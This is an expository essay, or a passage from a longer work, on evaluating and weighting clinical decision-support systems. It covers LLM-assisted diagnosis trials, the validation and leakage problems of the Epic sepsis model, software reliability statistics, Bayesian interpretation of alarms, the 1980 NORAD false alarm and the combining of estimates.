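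False statements are also hard to spot. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician review of 1,469 consultations from 2024 in which Kenyan clinicians had used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Fifty of the model's answers (3.4%) contained fabricated or inaccurate content. One expanded "FGC", a clinician's abbreviation for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". Another stated that the patient had no signs of dehydration, when the notes did not mention hydration. A third flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although Nairobi is about 1,800 metres above sea level, where lower readings are normal. A clinician would catch the first error at once, but the other two read like correct statements, and to catch them she would have to check the notes or know the effect of altitude. Omissions are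 even harder to spot, because a paragraph that leaves out a necessary test still looks complete, whereas a forgotten case in a transition table leaves a visible blank.

### Doctors with GPT-4 on written cases

The first well-known randomised trial dates from late 2023. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. The cases came from real patients and were unpublished, so the model could not have seen them in training. All the doctors could use their normal resources, such as Google and the reference site UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who did not know which doctors had GPT-4 scored the diagnoses each doctor considered, the evidence given for and against each diagnosis, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

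Doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, points out that this interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%, and its estimated advantage over doctors without it was 16 points. The confidence interval for that advantage was wide, from 2 to 30, because GPT-4's results alone came from three runs through the same six cases.

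The doctors gained little from a model that did well alone, and the trial did not test why. Possible reasons are that the doctors wrote their prompts unaided, while the researchers had refined theirs over several rounds, and that only 8 of the 50 doctors used such a model every week. The doctors may also have stuck to their first impressions and dismissed correct suggestions.

Results were better for treatment questions. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors answered open-ended questions about managing patients in five written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored higher than those with conventional resources alone, but they took longer, as Bokov and colleagues note, and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

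*From Tool to Teammate* reports a later trial that changed how doctors and the model worked together. Everett, Bunning and Chen gave a version of GPT-4 standing instructions to collaborate on a diagnosis, then tested it with 70 clinicians. Some clinicians received the model's opinion first, while others used it as a second opinion. The model then wrote a synthesis. Clinicians scored 85% when the model went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% for those using conventional resources. The trial introduced the new instructions and the new workflow together, so it can't show which of them helped. It does suggest that the disappointing result of 2023 was partly due to how the doctors used the model. But according to Bokov and colleagues, the joint workflows did not show a clear advantage over the AI alone.

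Written cases also spare the doctor the work of getting information from a patient. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some of them, an assistant running on GPT-4o and a smaller version of that model followed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. The doctors' top three diagnoses included the correct one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% of those without it. The comparison favours the assistant because the unassisted doctors could not look anything up. The researchers' affiliations include the assistant's maker.

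### When the advice is wrong

All these averages combine good advice with bad. Qazi and colleagues separated the two in a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. As NEJM Clinician reports, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy received six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o. The researchers gave one group error-free answers and inserted clinically significant errors into the other group's. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted the model, and those exposed to the flawed answers scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

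So doctors with 20 hours of training were still susceptible to bad advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped. It also compared bad advice only with good advice, so it can't show that a doctor with a faulty model does worse than a doctor without one.

Developers often try to make errors easier to catch by having the model cite sources. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents and passes the most relevant passages to the model, which answers from them and lists the ones it used. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built CORA, a system of this kind for skin diseases, and tested it with Llama-4 Scout, a model whose weights anyone can download. Forty-six doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They answered each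 question alone, then saw CORA's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own.

The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They changed 110 answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. No group answered twice without CORA, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look. The more worrying result appears when disagreements between the doctors and CORA are split by whether the doctor thought a source supported CORA's answer.

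| | Doctor saw a supporting source | Doctor saw no supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, doctor wrong at first: doctor ended up right | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, doctor right at first: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When CORA was wrong, no source could have proved its answer. A passage can cover the right disease and drug without proving the claim, and doctors often mistook such passages for proof. The bottom row contains only 48 decisions, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the sources at random, so the doctors may have been least sure of themselves on the questions where the sources seemed to support the answer. Even so, it would be a mistake to treat citations as a safeguard before testing whether people can tell a relevant source from one that proves the claim.

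The simulated consultations in Spain show why such studies need a baseline to measure over-reliance. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of consultations. The assistant also ran in the background of the unassisted consultations, and doctors who could not see its wrong suggestion made the same mistake 38.8% of the time. Only the 17-point difference could be due to the advice, and the study was too small to rule out chance.

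### Real patients in Kenya

Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, built GPT-4o into its electronic records. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often have no senior doctor to ask. The 2024 version of the tool gave advice when the clinician pressed a button.

In the review of 1,469 consultations, Agweyu and colleagues found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 answers, 37 of them with major safety concerns. The most common problem was an inappropriate drug. Clinicians adopted the harmful advice wholly or partly in 67 of the 115 cases. The reviewers also found safety concerns in 547 of the clinicians' initial notes, and the advice reduced a risk in 118 cases. In 62% of consultations, clinicians changed nothing in response to the model. Follow-up found no patients harmed by the advice, but the review had no comparison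 group.

A randomised trial followed in 2025. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a new version of the tool and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The new version used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o at a temperature of 0.1. It read the notes as the clinician typed them and automatically displayed a green, yellow or red signal. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and having a missed diagnosis or other safety event.

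Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, however, the result favoured the tool, with an odds ratio of 0.77. The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, and one clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but 9% of the others. If failures are more common at such a clinic, they raise the AI group's unadjusted rate whatever effect the tool has. The adjusted estimate amounts to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the data are compatible with anything from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it is good evidence against a large benefit but doesn't tell us much about whether there is a small one.

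The trial found clearer effects on clinicians' notes. Experts who rated 2,000 sets of notes were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan when the clinician had the tool. But clinicians could copy the model's text into their notes, so part of the improvement may be better writing rather than better care. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, while running the model cost 4 cents.

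A panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 of them and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 195 cases, partly followed it in 573 and ignored it in 232. The panel considered the clinician's choice unjustified in 716 cases. At most 82 of these involved neutral or unsafe advice, so the panel had approved the advice in at least 634. Clinicians in these clinics seem to have wrongly rejected good advice more often than they wrongly accepted bad advice.

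### Older models and newer ones

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and GPT-4o and Llama-4 Scout are also well behind the models available in autumn 2026. To give some idea of how much this matters, Chanda and colleagues tested several models without retrieval on questions from case reports published too late for any of the models to have trained on them. Llama 4 answered 51.3% correctly and GPT-5 77.1%. Bokov and colleagues compared eight newer systems on 190 published cases, and the best was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is no longer OpenAI's latest model. Another language model did the grading, after the researchers had calibrated it against doctors' ratings.

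The older trials therefore probably understate how accurate current models are, though perhaps not how difficult they are to use. A more accurate model gives bad advice less often, but a doctor who has seen it be right a hundred times may check its next answer less carefully. Researchers will need to repeat the Kenyan trial with a newer model to find out whether greater accuracy benefits patients.

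### How much weight?

The main argument for giving these models more weight is that they often do better alone than doctors do with their help. A large lung cancer study, *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), found the same pattern as the 2023 trial. The researchers asked 250 doctors to write treatment plans for difficult cases and scored how fully each plan met the requirements senior specialists had set for that case. Some of the researchers work for the company that developed the system. The three studies in the table used different scoring methods, so figures can be compared only within a row.

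| Study | Doctors without the model | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 74 | 76 | 92 |
| Chanda and colleagues, skin disease questions | 70.8 | 82.6 | 87.5 (calculated) |
| Wang and colleagues, lung cancer plans | 53.4 | 66.3 | about 85 |

In each study, a doctor who just copied the model would have scored higher than the average doctor who used both the model and her own judgement. A later section describes exceptions to this pattern. Part of the improvement in the lung cancer study came from access to information, since doctors who could only search the system's knowledge base scored 61.1.

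Supporters can also point to the Kenyan clinics, where reviewers found safety concerns in 37% of the clinicians' own notes and harmful recommendations in 8% of the model's answers. These are different measures, but without the model's imperfect advice, patients often depend on an overworked clinician who has nobody to ask.

One objection is that, in the written cases, somebody had already examined the patient, chosen the relevant findings and summarised them, as in MYCIN's trial half a century ago. For this reason, Goh and colleagues warn against using their result to justify diagnosis without a doctor. Scores for written plans also reward mentioning the right things and don't measure whether a patient gets through treatment safely.

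Chen and colleagues tried to test the whole course of care. They replayed 300 cases, most of them real hospital admissions, and gave AI systems the evidence in stages, so that each decision used only what was known at the time. In the 96 admissions from a Chinese cardiology department, the systems included GPT-5.6 Sol. Among the runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, 55.2% included at least one decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. This figure also covers much smaller models, so GPT-5.6 Sol's own rate may be considerably lower. It measures foreseeable harm, since no patient received the advice. Typical failures were omitting an urgent action and settling on a diagnosis too early. Chen and colleagues cite similar research on single consultations, where omissions accounted for most of the severe potential harm.

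The same study suggests that doctors may not be able to correct the model easily. Systems fixed 24.8% of their initial errors when told only that their decision was rejected and that they should reconsider, and 73.6% when told the problem, the correct action and the reason. But 30.2% of those corrected runs then introduced a new potentially unsafe element, compared with 19.7% after a simple rejection. A doctor who can give such a detailed correction already knows the answer, and still has to check the model's revised response.

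Given these findings, a doctor has good reason to investigate when the model raises a diagnosis she had not considered, because she can often confirm or exclude it with a test. She should give much less weight to the absence of new suggestions, since the model's most dangerous errors tend to be omissions.

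## How can a system's reliability be known before anyone depends on it?

Before a hospital or an airline relies on a decision-support system, engineers can examine how it works, prove that it has certain properties, or test it on a sample of cases. How much they learn from each method depends on the kind of system.

| System | What people can inspect | What they can prove | What they can only sample | Failures that can slip through |
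|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule base | Every rule, and the rules behind each answer | For small rule bases, that no rules conflict and every listed case gets an answer | Whether the advice suits real patients | Missing rules, double-counted evidence, cases outside the list |
| State machine | Every state and transition | That the model never reaches a forbidden state | Whether sensors and people behave as the model assumes | Wrong requirements, code that differs from the model, unforeseen situations |
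| Neural network | Inputs, training data and weights, though single weights mean little | For some networks, limits on the output over a defined range of inputs | Accuracy and calibration | Shortcuts that also work on the test cases, rare groups, distribution shift |
| Large language model | Instructions, retrieved documents and the answer itself | Very little about the content of an answer | Accuracy, omissions and stability under rewording | Questions nobody tried, omissions the graders overlooked, changes between versions |

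Every row of the table includes sampling. Even a proof about TCAS II depends on assumptions about altimeters and pilots that someone has to check by observation. A regression model, such as the first Epic sepsis model, falls between a rule base and a neural network because its weights come from training but people can read them one by one.

### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a system gets through n test cases without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean result is

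(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np).

If a system has a small probability p of failing on each independent case, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases drops to 5% when np is about 3. After n cases without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n. A developer who wants to claim fewer than one failure in 10,000 cases at this confidence level needs about 30,000 cases without a failure. If one case fails, the requirement rises to about 47,000 cases.

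Small trials give only weak evidence of reliability. In a trial on ten meningitis cases, the treatments MYCIN recommended covered every treatable organism. With so few cases, MYCIN could still fail to cover a treatable organism in up to 26% of such cases (the exact one-sided 95% upper bound).

The cases must also be independent. The Epic software scores each patient every 15 minutes, so 100 patients who stay about three days produce roughly 30,000 scores. But those scores come from only 100 patients, and an error about one patient will tend to repeat across that patient's scores.

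The test cases must also resemble real use, including its rare situations. If one patient in 1,000 has a transplanted kidney, a test on 30,000 patients includes about 30 of them. If the test finds no failures, the failure rate for transplant patients could still be as high as about 10%, even though the overall limit is one in 10,000. Testing must also start again with each new version of the software, unless the developer can show that the change does not affect the advice. This is a particular problem for language models, which their makers often replace.

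### Butler and Finelli's argument

For software that can crash an aircraft, one failure in 10,000 is far too many. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a typical requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Software that just meets it fails on average once in 10 billion hours. An engineer testing one copy would expect to wait over a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, she would still expect to wait 114 years.

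They then examined two ways to avoid such long tests. One is a reliability growth model, which tracks how the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs and extrapolates the trend. In one experiment, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% over the first six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation requirement after 23 fixes. But the later bugs cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

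The other way is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and take a majority vote of their outputs. Suppose each version fails on one input in a million. If the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input a second, the chance of a system failure within an hour is then about one in 100 million. If the versions tend to fail on the same inputs, that chance could be as high as one in 100.

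Knight and Leveson had tested this assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. They found far more shared errors than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers would have to measure the rate of shared errors directly, and that this would take as long as testing a single program to the same standard.

Their argument is weaker for systems that receive few inputs. If a system is consulted once a day and a computer can run each test case in a tenth of a second, testing it to the same requirement would take only about 1.3 years. Many advisory systems are consulted about that rarely. But someone must also know the right answer to each test case, and an expert can take much longer than a tenth of a second to answer a medical question.

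### Design evidence and prior knowledge

One reply to Butler and Finelli is that nobody relies on testing alone. Engineers also know how simple the program is, who reviewed it, what they have proved about it and how similar programs have performed. Bayes' theorem can combine this knowledge with test results.

Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 90% chance that a program has no dangerous fault, and a 10% chance that it has one that causes a failure in one case in 10,000. If 30,000 test cases pass without a failure, the chance that the fault exists falls to about 0.55%. But if the suspected fault causes a failure only once in 10 million cases, passing the same test barely lowers the chance below 10%. For very rare failures, nearly all the confidence comes from the judgement made before testing, and no one has the data to check such judgements to one part in a billion.

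Designers can make the judgement easier by pairing a complex program with a very simple backup. If the complex program fails once in 10,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that the backup has any fault, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most one in a million. This calculation assumes that the complex program's failures are unrelated to whether the backup contains a fault, which is a milder independence assumption than the voting scheme needs.

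Littlewood concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers should still calculate a reliability figure where they can. He thinks this is possible in at least one meaningful case, but unlikely to be practical in all of them. Safety standards are therefore unlikely to require the calculation, and a team that does only what the standard requires may miss a chance to reduce the risk.

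These limits hardly matter for a sepsis alert, which is wrong about so many patients that a few thousand hospitalisations are enough to estimate its error rates. The difficulty is making the test resemble actual use, and the Epic model's developer and its first outside evaluators got very different results.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic developed the first version of its sepsis prediction model from records of 405,000 patient encounters at three health care organisations. Epic's information sheet gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, which had supplied none of the original data. They found an AUC of 0.63.

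Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these hospitalisations, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67%). It raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, or 18% of the total, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. A clinician who responded only to the first alert for each patient would have evaluated eight patients for each case found.

Staff were already treating many of those cases. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 patients flagged. The hospital used a threshold score of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8.

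In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who worked on the evaluation, explains the gap between the tool's claimed and measured accuracy. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and had dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong by its own definition, but a score that predicts when doctors will act on sepsis is of little use to them.

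### When the answer leaks into the inputs

The first version of the sepsis model used antibiotic orders as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics. The order raises the patient's score, and at three o'clock the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. An analyst who compares the score with the time of onset will credit the model with a correct early prediction, although the doctor suspected sepsis first. This is an example of leakage, in which a model's inputs contain information about the outcome that would not be available when the prediction is needed.

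Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the effect in 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations. They calculated the first version's accuracy three times, each time using only scores from before a certain point.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
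| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (used to judge how severe an infection is). In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. In the last row, the one that matters for early warning, the model did no better than chance. Since 4.9% of all patients had sepsis, an alert gave the doctor almost no information.

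Some of the fall may simply reflect how few tests and orders the record contains early in a stay, which gives any model less to work with. But excluding scores that came after a blood culture order reduced the AUC to 0.53, whereas excluding those after a fluid order left it at 0.61. Doctors order cultures when they suspect infection, so this pattern fits leakage. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that some of the data probably encoded clinicians' suspicion of sepsis, perhaps unintentionally.

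The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model was a logistic regression, so failures like this are not limited to neural networks. In principle, a regression's flaws should be easier to find, because a doctor who saw antibiotics among the inputs could have guessed the problem. But that only helps if outsiders can see the model, and this one was proprietary. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that the Michigan researchers raised concerns about its opacity.

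### What the second version changed

Epic released a revised model in 2022. It replaced the regression with decision trees and let each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. It also adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* that this definition did not exist when it developed the first version.

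In a 2026 study of four health systems, Wong and colleagues scored the same patients with both versions. The new model's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the new model flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old model. When they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the new model's AUC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. This is good evidence that Epic fixed most of the leakage.

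The comparison may still slightly favour the new version, because staff saw only that version's alerts, and an alert can lead them to order the culture and antibiotics that make a patient count as septic.

The accuracy figures also leave out some patients. The new model can't score patients reliably in their first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded anyone who met the sepsis criteria before then. At Michigan this removed 30% of sepsis cases, so a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

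In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) evaluated the second version in the nine hospitals of the Mass General Brigham system after training it on local patients. They applied three official definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 hospital visits.

| Definition | Cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Based on Medicare's quality measure | 2,366 | 0.94 |
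| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Used by the Centers for Disease Control for surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

A supplier could therefore raise or lower the advertised accuracy by choosing a definition. The choice of patients affects it even more. About two-thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and only 0.3% of them had sepsis under the Sepsis-3 definition. A model can easily rank a patient with a sprained ankle below one with sepsis, and such comparisons raise the overall AUC. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75, which is more relevant to a doctor on a ward.

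Dutta and colleagues also repeated the test for leakage. Excluding scores after the first culture or antibiotic order did not reduce the AUC for Sepsis-3, but excluding scores after the first lactate order cut it from 0.89 to 0.75. A separate measure of precision improved at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop was due to leakage and how much to a change in the mix of patients.

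### Testing on the hospital's own patients

Local validation means testing a system on the patients of the hospital that plans to use it. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes an earlier study in which the Epic model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, which are the hospitals that most need help with sepsis. Yet Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install such tools without testing them first.

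A hospital testing a system on its own patients needs only about 100 sepsis cases to estimate a sensitivity of about 60% to within 10 percentage points. If 3.3% of patients develop sepsis, it can find that many cases in the records of about 3,000 hospitalisations. To compare age groups or wards, it needs about 100 cases in each.

Even with enough data, an analyst can overestimate a system's reliability. Tuttle and colleagues point out that the usual per-patient method counts only the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, but the whole stay for everyone else. It therefore ignores earlier false alarms in patients who later develop sepsis. Patients without sepsis also tend to leave quickly, after a median of 4.7 hours in the study's data, so the software has little time to raise a false alarm about them.

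### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the software runs on data from current patients, but staff don't see its output. Unlike a test on old records, this exposes the system to the delays and gaps in live data, such as a laboratory result that arrives an hour after the blood sample. Since the output can't influence treatment, it can't change the outcomes used to judge it.

Dutta's and Tuttle's teams both ran silent trials of the second version. Judging each score separately, with an eight-hour limit, Dutta and colleagues got an AUC of 0.84, well above Tuttle's 0.62. The trials differed in their hospitals and methods of analysis, and also in the model's training. Tuttle's hospitals used Epic's general version, while Dutta's used one trained on local patients. Local training may help a great deal, but Tuttle and colleagues warn against comparing the results directly.

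A silent trial can't show whether staff would notice the alerts, believe them or treat patients sooner. It is also hard to run once a hospital depends on a system. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently, but their hospitals needed working alerts.

### Monitoring after release

A system that passes these tests can still deteriorate as patients, equipment and staff habits change. The quickest warning sign is a change in the number of alerts, which a hospital can count every day without waiting to learn who had sepsis. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* used such counts to examine nurses' complaints of too many alerts during the pandemic. However, the number of alerts can stay steady while more of them go to the wrong patients, so the hospital also has to track accuracy. Dutta and colleagues recalculated the AUC every week for almost six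 months and found no decline.

They could do this because their alerts were silent. Once staff act on alerts, treatment changes the outcomes that the hospital uses to measure accuracy, so the alerts look less accurate the more harm they prevent. Suppose the software flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would develop sepsis without early treatment. Doctors respond to the alerts and prevent sepsis in 15 of those patients. The records then show only 25 cases, so the software seems to be right 25% of the time instead of 40%.

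Alerts can also raise the apparent accuracy. Of the 60 patients who would not have developed sepsis, ten may have failing organs for some other reason. If the alert leads doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for them, all ten meet the Sepsis-3 definition, and the apparent accuracy rises from 25% to 35%. A hospital that sees only the final figure can't tell how large either effect was.

Retraining on such records can make the model dangerous. The 15 patients whom early treatment saved appear in the data as patients who had warning signs and stayed well. A new model may learn that those signs are harmless and stop raising the alerts that prompted the treatment. Models trained on the pneumonia records from the 1990s were wrong about asthma for the same reason.

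According to Wong and colleagues, there is no standard solution to this problem. One option is to withhold alerts from a randomly chosen group of patients. The hospital can then measure the accuracy of the scores in that group, and compare its outcomes with those of the other patients to see whether the alerts help. Epic (2021) cited an independent study in which its sepsis warnings led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes. In the same year, the Michigan team found an AUC of 0.63. Both findings could be right, because even a poor alert may prompt staff to examine a patient sooner. Withholding alerts becomes harder to justify as doctors come to trust them, so the best time for a randomised comparison is when a hospital first switches them on.

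## How much should a recommendation change the decision?

When a patient sets off an alert, the doctor can't decide what to do from the alert's accuracy alone, even if the hospital has tested it properly and trusts the results. She also needs to know how likely the illness was beforehand and how much harm each kind of mistake would do. With all three, she can calculate how much the alert should change her decision.

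### From an alarm to a probability

If 100 of 10,000 cases (1%) are real, an alarm with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 9,900, which makes 495 false alarms. So 90 of the 585 alarms are real, or about 15%.

Bayes' theorem gives the same answer in terms of odds:

odds after the alarm = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The alarm sounds in 90% of real cases and 5% of the others, so the likelihood ratio when it sounds is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. This raises the odds from 1:99 to 18:99, a probability of 15.4%. When it stays quiet, the likelihood ratio is 0.10 / 0.95, or about 0.105, and the probability falls from 1% to about 0.11%.

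The ratio of 18 means that an alarm should multiply the doctor's odds of a real case by 18, so her final estimate also depends on the base rate. After an alarm, the chance of a real case is 67% on a ward where 10% of patients have the condition, but under 2% in a population where one in 1,000 has it.

If the alarm comes from a score, 18 is an average over every score above the threshold. A score just above the threshold is weaker evidence of illness than one far above it. A doctor who can see the score and knows how often patients with similar scores turned out to be ill can therefore make a better judgment than one who sees only the alarm.

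### When the probability is high enough to act

Let p be the probability that the case is real. If the doctor acts, she pays the cost of a false alarm with probability 1 − p. If she doesn't act, she pays the cost of a miss with probability p. Each cost is the extra harm compared with having done the right thing. Acting has the lower expected cost when

p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss)).

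If a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for treatment is a probability of 1/21, or about 4.8%. After an alarm, the probability is 15.4%, so she should treat the patient, even though the patient probably doesn't have the condition. Over 10,000 patients, counting a false alarm as one unit of harm, treating nobody causes 2,000 units and treating everybody causes 9,900. Treating only those who set off the alarm causes 695 units, with 495 from false alarms and 200 from ten misses.

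Suppose instead that the alarm reports a missile attack, the action is to launch missiles in return, and launching in error would be 999 times as bad as failing to respond to a real attack. The threshold for launching is then 999/1,000, or 99.9%, so a 15.4% chance of a real attack is far too low.

An alarm should change a decision only when it moves the probability across the threshold for acting. With a base rate of 1%, this alarm does so for thresholds between 0.11% and 15.4%, which means a miss has to be between about 5.5 and 940 times as bad as a false alarm. Above that range, the doctor should act even when the alarm is silent, and below it, she should wait for more evidence even when the alarm sounds.

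Each possible action also has its own probability threshold. Examining the patient takes only a few minutes, so a very small probability justifies it, while an operation requires a much higher one. Software that only recommends "treat" has already applied somebody's threshold, so a doctor whose patient would suffer unusually badly from the drug needs to know the probability behind the recommendation.

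### Four alarms, or one fault four times

More alarms can make the missile commander 99.9% sure of an attack, if they are independent of one another both when there is an attack and when there isn't. Each such alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 18.

| Independent alarms | Odds of a real case | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| One | 18 to 99 | 15.4% |
| Two | about 3.3 to 1 | 76.6% |
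| Three | about 59 to 1 | 98.3% |
| Four | about 1,060 to 1 | 99.91% |

Three alarms leave him just short of the threshold, and the fourth takes him over it. Now suppose all four alarms read the same sensor, and a fault in that sensor sets them all off in 1% of cases without an attack. Each alarm still has a specificity of 0.95 when tested alone, but the chance of four false alarms together rises from six in a million to about 1%. The combined likelihood ratio falls from about 105,000 to about 66, and the probability of an attack after four alarms is 40%.

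Adding more alarms of this kind hardly helps. Since the shared fault sets off all of them 1% of the time, their combined likelihood ratio can never exceed 100, and the probability can't rise above about 50%. An engineer who wants a commander to be able to reach 99.9% has to provide evidence that doesn't pass through that sensor.

Something similar happened at American command posts on 3 June 1980. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the events from declassified documents and a report to the Senate. At about 2:25 a.m. a display at Strategic Air Command showed two incoming missiles, then 200 18 seconds later. Within about two minutes the duty controller ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. Ten minutes after that, a display at the Pentagon's command centre also showed 200 missiles.

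Both displays received their figures from NORAD, the air defence command, so the second didn't independently confirm the first. A 47-cent chip was inserting stray 2s into NORAD's messages, though this doesn't explain every number that appeared. The command posts also had independent evidence from some of the satellites and radars, which sent them data directly and showed no attack. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* criticises the operators for giving so much weight to the displays when they had this evidence. Starting the engines is easier to defend, because the crews could switch them off again and soon did.

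### Combining two estimates

Many recommendations are numbers. Suppose a doctor has to choose an emergency drug dose for a child she can't weigh. She estimates that the child weighs 20 kg, and software estimates 17 kg from the child's height. On average, neither her estimates nor the software's are too high or too low. Her errors have a standard deviation σh of 2 kg, and the software's have a standard deviation σa of 1 kg.

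If she puts a weight w on the software's estimate and 1 − w on her own, the variance of the combined error is

w²σa² + (1 − w)²σh² + 2w(1 − w)ρσhσa,

where ρ is the correlation between her errors and the software's. The variance is smallest when

w = (σh² − ρσhσa) / (σh² + σa² − 2ρσhσa).

The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) traces this method to Bates and Granger's 1969 work on pairs of economic forecasts. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) gives the formula for any number of forecasts, which reduces to the one above when there are two.

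If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and w = 4/5 = 0.8, so the doctor should use 0.8 × 17 + 0.2 × 20 = 17.6 kg. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) uses a Bayesian rule that gives the same weight. The rule treats the person's view as a prior belief and the advice as a noisy measurement, and weights each by 1 over its variance.

The combined estimate has a standard error of 0.89 kg, compared with 1 kg for the software alone, so including her less accurate estimate still reduces the error. A plain average of the two has a standard error of 1.12 kg, which is worse than using the software's figure alone.

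Her errors may well be correlated with the software's, because both rely largely on the child's height and will underestimate a child who is heavy for that height. If ρ is 0.5, the formula gives w = 3/3 = 1, and she should use the software's 17 kg. Her error is then the software's error plus some extra noise, so her estimate adds nothing.

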